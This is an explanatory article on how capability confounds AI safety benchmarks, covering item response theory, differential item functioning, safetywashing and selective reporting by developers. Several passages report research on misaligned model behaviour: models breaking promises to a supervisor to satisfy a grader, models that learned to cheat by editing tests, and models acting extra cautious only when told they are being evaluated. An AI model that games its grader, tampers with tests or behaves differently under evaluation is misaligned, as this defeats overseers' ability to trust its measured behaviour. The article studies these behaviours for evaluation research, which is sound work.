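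The equation also can't do much about ceiling effects. On Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that these models' ability estimates still range from 1.19 to 6.06, with nearly five units separating a model that scores 0.957 from one that scores 0.999. On 1,000 items, those scores correspond to 43 unsafe responses and 1 unsafe response. The two models do differ, but the ability estimate for the safer one is imprecise because one more unsafe response would double its failure rate.

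Sometimes no set of items suits both models. Suppose two models have abilities of −2 and 2, and every item has a discrimination of 2. The strong model passes more than 99.9% of the items that the weak one passes half the time. On items of difficulty 0, the weak model passes 2% and the strong one 98%. A tester can still link the two models through others of intermediate ability, but the comparison then depends on the equation holding across the whole range of abilities.

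### Matching models of equal ability

A tester can also keep the items the same and choose models with equal capability scores. Regression to the mean affects this kind of matching too. Suppose one developer's models average 50 on a capability test and another's average 70, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The tester picks a model from each developer that scored 60. The best estimate of a model's true capability is

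group average + reliability × (score − group average)

This gives 58 for the first model and 62 for the second, so a fifth of the original 20-point gap remains. On a safety test where scores rise with capability, the second developer would have an unearned advantage. A long test solves most of this problem because its scores are more reliable. With the reliability of 0.96 that Wang and colleagues estimated for their MMLU scores, the remaining gap would be only 0.8 points.

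Models with equal overall scores can also behave quite differently. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 whose abilities a 40-item test couldn't separate on any of the eight benchmarks. The models in each pair still scored differently on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of this difference is noise, because models don't always repeat their answers.

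Differential item functioning occurs when test-takers from different groups perform systematically differently on an item despite having equal ability. It is separate from any difference in the groups' averages. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for it in HarmBench results from 81 models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared groups item by item within each band. Closed models scored much higher than open ones on average (0.776 against 0.507), but no item functioned differently between the two groups.

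When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall score, 13 of 398 items still showed a difference between the two groups. Only one item did when they matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. One explanation is that models with similar overall scores had different strengths. For instance, whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it has memorised, so a model can pass these items because it hasn't memorised the text, even if it wouldn't have withheld it.

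But the narrower matching may also have hidden real differences between the developers. As Stewart and colleagues note, the ability estimates come from the same items they are testing, so a developer's particular strength in one area can affect the estimates. The groups are also small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones spread over three bands. And because the models are matched on refusal itself, the analysis provides little information about capability. To control for capability, a tester would need to match models on a separate capability test.

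Differential item functioning seems to be very common across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared items with their English versions and found differential functioning in 48% of items on the mathematics benchmark MGSM and 32% on MMLU. The average shift in difficulty across all items would change a model's 50% chance of passing an item by about 22 percentage points. Items matched for difficulty in English may therefore be badly mismatched in Swahili.

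Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, built such shifts into a model of safety in ten languages:

chance of a safe response = σ(*a* × (model's safety in that language − prompt's difficulty in that language))

They split each prompt's difficulty into its difficulty in English, a general effect of the language, and a shift specific to that prompt and language. To separate the last two, they needed anchor items, which are prompts that are about equally hard in every language once the general effect is removed. They chose the 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least across languages. If those prompts do vary, the error affects the estimates for all the others.

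Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 model configurations were least safe in English. Grok models, for example, gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali prompts explains little of this difference. Incomprehension accounted for only 2.2% of the Grok responses overall, and correcting for it changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The 61 configurations provide less evidence than 61 separate models would, because they come from 16 base models with different sampling settings.

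All these methods assume that a model's responses reflect its usual behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then applied a statistic that detects unlikely patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it flagged at least 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only on some items, but only 35% of runs in which it was extra cautious on every item. A model that is extra cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Matching on ability could therefore pair a model that is cautious only during tests with one that is always cautious.

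### Comparing a model with itself

The closest match for a model is usually another version of the same model. A developer can compare one base model with and without an intervention, or test one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) under two conditions. Both sides of the comparison start with the same knowledge and skills, so neither design needs a capability index or a panel. But these designs measure only how the intervention or condition affects that model, so they can't by themselves show whether one developer's models are safer than another's.

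The intervention may also change capability, as in the earlier example of safety training, so both versions need testing on harmless tasks. A developer comparing two fine-tuning methods can also stop each run at the same task accuracy. But a checkpoint that reached the target partly by luck will probably do worse on a second test, so the developer should measure each checkpoint's accuracy again on new questions.

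*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used contrasting conditions to study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Normally, the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

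Both copies then took a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The models were an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
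| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

The last row is the difference between the logits of the two rates. Højmark and colleagues prefer this scale for their main measure because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

Comparing two conditions also cancels out side effects that they share. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the original model with only one fine-tuned copy would have mixed this effect with reward-seeking.

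Within each column, the two copies started with identical capability. But the claim that reward-seeking grew during training depends on comparing the columns, and the late checkpoint is more capable. Its preference for the grader might have stayed the same while it became better at remembering and applying the documents.

Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility in a larger experiment on coding style, using four checkpoints and 14 coding tests. The documents said, for instance, that the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones. The average gap in favour of the grader rose during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This suggests that the late checkpoint wasn't simply more responsive to every belief about what someone wanted. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a model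 indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered the documents.

Their other checks tested memory more directly. All four checkpoints could recall the documents accurately when asked, but during the coding tests the late checkpoint mentioned them in its reasoning more often, even when its reasoning was no longer than the early checkpoint's. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap in favour of the grader still grew. But on ten of the 14 tests, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, and those few may be unusual. Better use of the documents probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it could explain part of it. The promise-breaking result is less certain in this respect, because these checks covered only coding style.

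The same method also gave sensible results on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5. These comparisons hold the base model fixed, but the training could have changed its skills as well as its motives.

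## Does safetywashing come from unnormalised metrics?

If a safety score rises with capability, a developer that trains a bigger model gets a better score without doing any safety work. The developer can truthfully report the improvement, and many readers will assume that the model is better behaved. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called nostalgebraist suggests that a metric can be used for safetywashing as long as it increases a lot when capability increases.

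Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues compare AI with ordinary computing, where people can fairly easily tell whether an update made a system faster or more secure. They argue that if speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety are in AI, people might pass off speed improvements as security research.

Confounded metrics therefore make safetywashing easy, but that doesn't mean they cause it. If everyone corrected every safety score for capability, one common kind of misleading claim would disappear, but most other kinds would remain.

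### Motives for safetywashing

Ren and colleagues describe three sources of safetywashing:

- **Association.** People treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it, even if a different framing and author list would make it look like ordinary capability work.
- **Public relations.** Companies report safety metrics that follow capability in order to look responsible, especially when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny.
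- **Grant applications.** Researchers describe capability work as safety work because funders want to pay for safety.

None of these sources of safetywashing is a metric, and only public relations, as Ren and colleagues describe it, relies on one. A well-known name or a well-written grant application can make capability research look like safety research without any benchmark. Better metrics might still help, since a funder who cared enough could ask applicants for evidence of differential safety progress. The paper gives no figures for how common each source is, so it's hard to say how much safetywashing depends on scores.

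### A reading test reported as a safety result

Ren and colleagues' clearest example of a misused score is accuracy on BBQ's "disambiguated" questions. These test reading comprehension, because the passage gives the information needed to answer them, but Google DeepMind reported the results as a measure of safety.

Ren and colleagues cite the report *Gemma* (2024), which describes a family of open Google models. *Gemma* and its successor, *Gemma 2* (2024), both list accuracy on disambiguated questions among their safety results. The table adds the capability index that Ren and colleagues calculated for three of the models.

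| Model | Capability index | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | −4.07 | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | −1.15 | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.72 | 97.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 2 2.6B | – | 83.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 88.6% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 86.0% | 86.9% |

Accuracy on the disambiguated questions rises by 18 points from the smallest Gemma 2 model to the largest, but accuracy on the ambiguous ones rises by only 3. Someone who used the disambiguated score to measure bias would think the larger models were much fairer. Correcting for capability should remove most of that apparent difference in fairness.

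But the correction would make the comparison with Mistral more misleading. Gemma 1.1 7B beats Mistral by 0.6 points on the disambiguated questions and loses by 11.5 on the ambiguous ones. Gemma scores lower on the capability index, so a regression would predict a lower disambiguated score for it than for Mistral. Correcting for capability would therefore widen Gemma's lead on the disambiguated questions and make it look even safer.

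The underlying problem is that accuracy on disambiguated questions doesn't measure bias, corrected or not. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which introduces a Filipino version of the benchmark, points out that low accuracy on these questions doesn't necessarily indicate bias, because it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the biased ones. BBQ has a separate score for that:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers/answers other than "unknown") − 1

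Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 disambiguated questions right. The right answer fits the stereotype in 50 of the questions and contradicts it in the other 50. All 20 of the first model's mistakes follow the stereotype, so it gives 70 stereotyped answers and has a bias score of 0.4. The second model makes 10 mistakes in each direction, so it gives 50 stereotyped answers and has a bias score of 0. If the models are equally capable, any correction for capability leaves their accuracy scores equal, even though only the first is biased.

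Some of this misreporting may come from a simple misunderstanding. *BharatBBQ* (2025), which adapts the benchmark to India, treats low accuracy on either kind of question as a sign of bias, although it also reports bias scores.

### Choosing what to report

A company can also mislead by choosing which results to emphasise. *Gemma* concludes that its models outperform competitors on "6 standard safety benchmarks", but it doesn't name the six alongside that claim, and its main safety table has ten rows. Counting wins gives a lead of 0.6 points as much weight as a deficit of 11.5. To Google's credit, the table includes the unfavourable results, so a careful reader can check the claim.

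This kind of selection works just as well with corrected scores. Suppose a developer has ten independent safety scores, all properly corrected for capability, and its model is exactly average on every one. Because of random error, its three best results will be about 1.1 standard errors above average. If the developer reports only those three, its model will look safer than its competitors.

Developers can even choose between parts of one benchmark. HaluEval tests whether models recognise made-up content. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the capability correlation was 0.89 for the dialogue part but 0.18 for the question-answering part. A developer with a more capable model would probably benefit from reporting the dialogue score. Someone who wanted to show that HaluEval doesn't follow capability could report the question-answering result.

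Other claims go beyond what any benchmark score can support. Yu and colleagues show that a refusal rate is a poor measure of what users will encounter. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.8%), but sexual content came up 7.5 times as often in a large collection of real chats. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model responds harmfully by multiplying the share of requests it doesn't refuse by how common those requests are. By that estimate, this model would produce harmful sexual content nearly ten times as often as violent or extremist content, a difference that correcting the refusal rates for capability wouldn't reveal.

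The way to fix an overbroad claim is to narrow it. OpenAI did this with its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limitations, noting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Do norms for corrected metrics last?

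Ren and colleagues doubt that an agreement among researchers to use corrected metrics would last. Their main example is research on image corruptions. Early work proposed metrics that controlled for capability, such as relative corruption error, but they say later work drifted towards tests whose scores correlate more closely with capability. They argue that once a safety metric becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to improve scores on it in the easiest way, by making models more capable.

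The history is more mixed than this suggests. Ren and colleagues cite only one later paper as evidence of the drift, and they mention that researchers who develop methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs still commonly compare them on the same model. Image researchers also kept working on another capability correction, effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues defined in 2020 and Shi and colleagues were still refining in 2023. Norms may last longer among researchers comparing methods than among companies advertising products.

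Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, so that nobody can leave it out. Their example is RMS calibration error, which drops the part of the Brier score that mostly reflects accuracy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025) give similar advice about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning. Its creators gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't count against it, but other testers may not. Bean and colleagues suggest having every model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program evaluates.

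A benchmark designed to measure something other than capability may still track capability. AdvGLUE takes tasks from an older language benchmark, GLUE, and adds typos, paraphrases and other attacks to test robustness. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 0.66 for AdvGLUE and 0.62 for the GLUE tasks that it and a harder successor are based on, so the attacks did not separate robustness from capability. Hostile users seemed to make more difference on RuLES, which tests whether models follow rules. Its capability correlation was 0.42 in basic scenarios and 0.16 when users tried to trick the model into breaking the rules, but with only 26 models, that difference could be due to chance.

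### Gaming a corrected score

Corrected scores also give developers new ways to make a model look good, because someone has to choose the capability index, the panel and the baseline.

The five invented models from the first section show how much a residual can depend on the panel. T had a residual of +1, the third best. Suppose T's developer adds a sixth model to the panel that is as capable as T but has a safety score of only 50. The regression line becomes flatter, and the safety score it predicts for T falls from 72 to about 64. T's residual rises to +9, the best of the six, even though T hasn't changed and the developer has used correct data and a standard method.

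The developer could instead choose a capability test on which T does unusually badly. This would raise T's residual just as underperforming on purpose would, but the developer would only have to look through T's existing results.

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' responses to American teenagers in scenarios involving suicide attempts, combining the quality of the responses with the likely number of conversations. They estimated that the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 times as high as that from Claude Sonnet 5, but that GPT-5.6 Sol has 20 times as many of these conversations. Per conversation, the potential harm is about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. A public health official needs the total, while someone choosing a chatbot needs the rate, but each company could advertise whichever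 figure made its model look safer.

Readers can learn to check whether an uncorrected safety score is confounded by capability. The choices behind a corrected score are harder to see, so it may mislead people who know about the confound and think the correction has removed it. Developers would have less room to pick a correction that favours their models if someone else chose the capability index and the panel of models before seeing the results.

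### What benchmark authors and developers report

Few benchmark papers report enough for a reader to check for a capability confound. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 35% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar. Such comparisons can provide convergent evidence, but finding a capability confound requires comparing the benchmark with tests of something different.

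Bean and colleagues recommend testing unrelated skills separately and adjusting for them, and checking whether models' mistakes vary with something other than the trait being measured. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, mention in only one sentence that scores may mainly reflect capability, and none of their ten recommendations is to control for it. They also find that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which can hide the difference between a refusal and a failed attempt.

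AI companies tend to compare a new model with their previous one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but falls short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Neither company gives a capability correlation or a capability-matched baseline with these comparisons. The new model is usually more capable than the old one, so readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement came from safety work.

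Capability probably doesn't explain most of OpenAI's result, though. Jailbreak resistance has correlated only weakly with capability in the studies described earlier, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Anthropic's result is harder to interpret. Its more capable models may be better aligned because they are more capable, or because they had better alignment training.

Both companies also report over-refusal, which is a partial control. OpenAI says Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says that in cybersecurity tests for Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. These comparisons help rule out the possibility that a model simply refuses more of everything, but they don't rule out capability as the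 explanation, because a model that understands requests better could improve on both measures without being any more cautious.

A closer match is possible when a company releases one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model, with additional safeguards in Fable for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. So if Fable gives less help than Mythos with the same harmful requests, the safeguards are the likely reason.

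Companies don't always present greater capability as good news for safety, though. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much.

### When a capability gain is a safety gain

Developers also have a good case for taking credit for improvements that come from capability. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that invents 10% of its references with one that invents 3%. Its doctors now have a safer tool, and patients benefit equally whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues themselves found that more capable models tend to do better on hallucination tests.

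Ren and colleagues recommend that developers avoid claiming improved safety without differential progress. That seems too strict when a model hallucinates less because it is more capable. Saying that the new model hallucinates less is true and useful, though it may be false to say that safety research caused the reduction or that the model is safer overall. As they point out, the same increase in capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful to someone building a weapon.

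Their main reply is that if a problem will shrink as models grow, safety researchers should leave it to capability researchers and work on problems that won't. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that little compute may be available for safety once AI systems automate AI research, so using it on goals that amount to making models smarter would be a waste.

This is a good reason to measure capability correlations, but it depends on past trends continuing without the work that produced them. If truthfulness has improved with scale partly because developers trained for it, the improvement could stall when safety researchers move on and nobody replaces them.

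Successful safety research can also make a benchmark look worse by this standard. Ren and colleagues hope for techniques that make safety improve along with capability. Suppose five models have capability scores from 40 to 80, and all of them score 40 on safety. A new technique then adds half a point of safety for every point of capability, raising their safety scores to between 60 and 80. Every model has gained at least 20 points, but safety is now perfectly correlated with capability, so every residual is zero and the benchmark counts as prone to safetywashing. A tester would have to compare the same models with and without the technique to see what it achieved.
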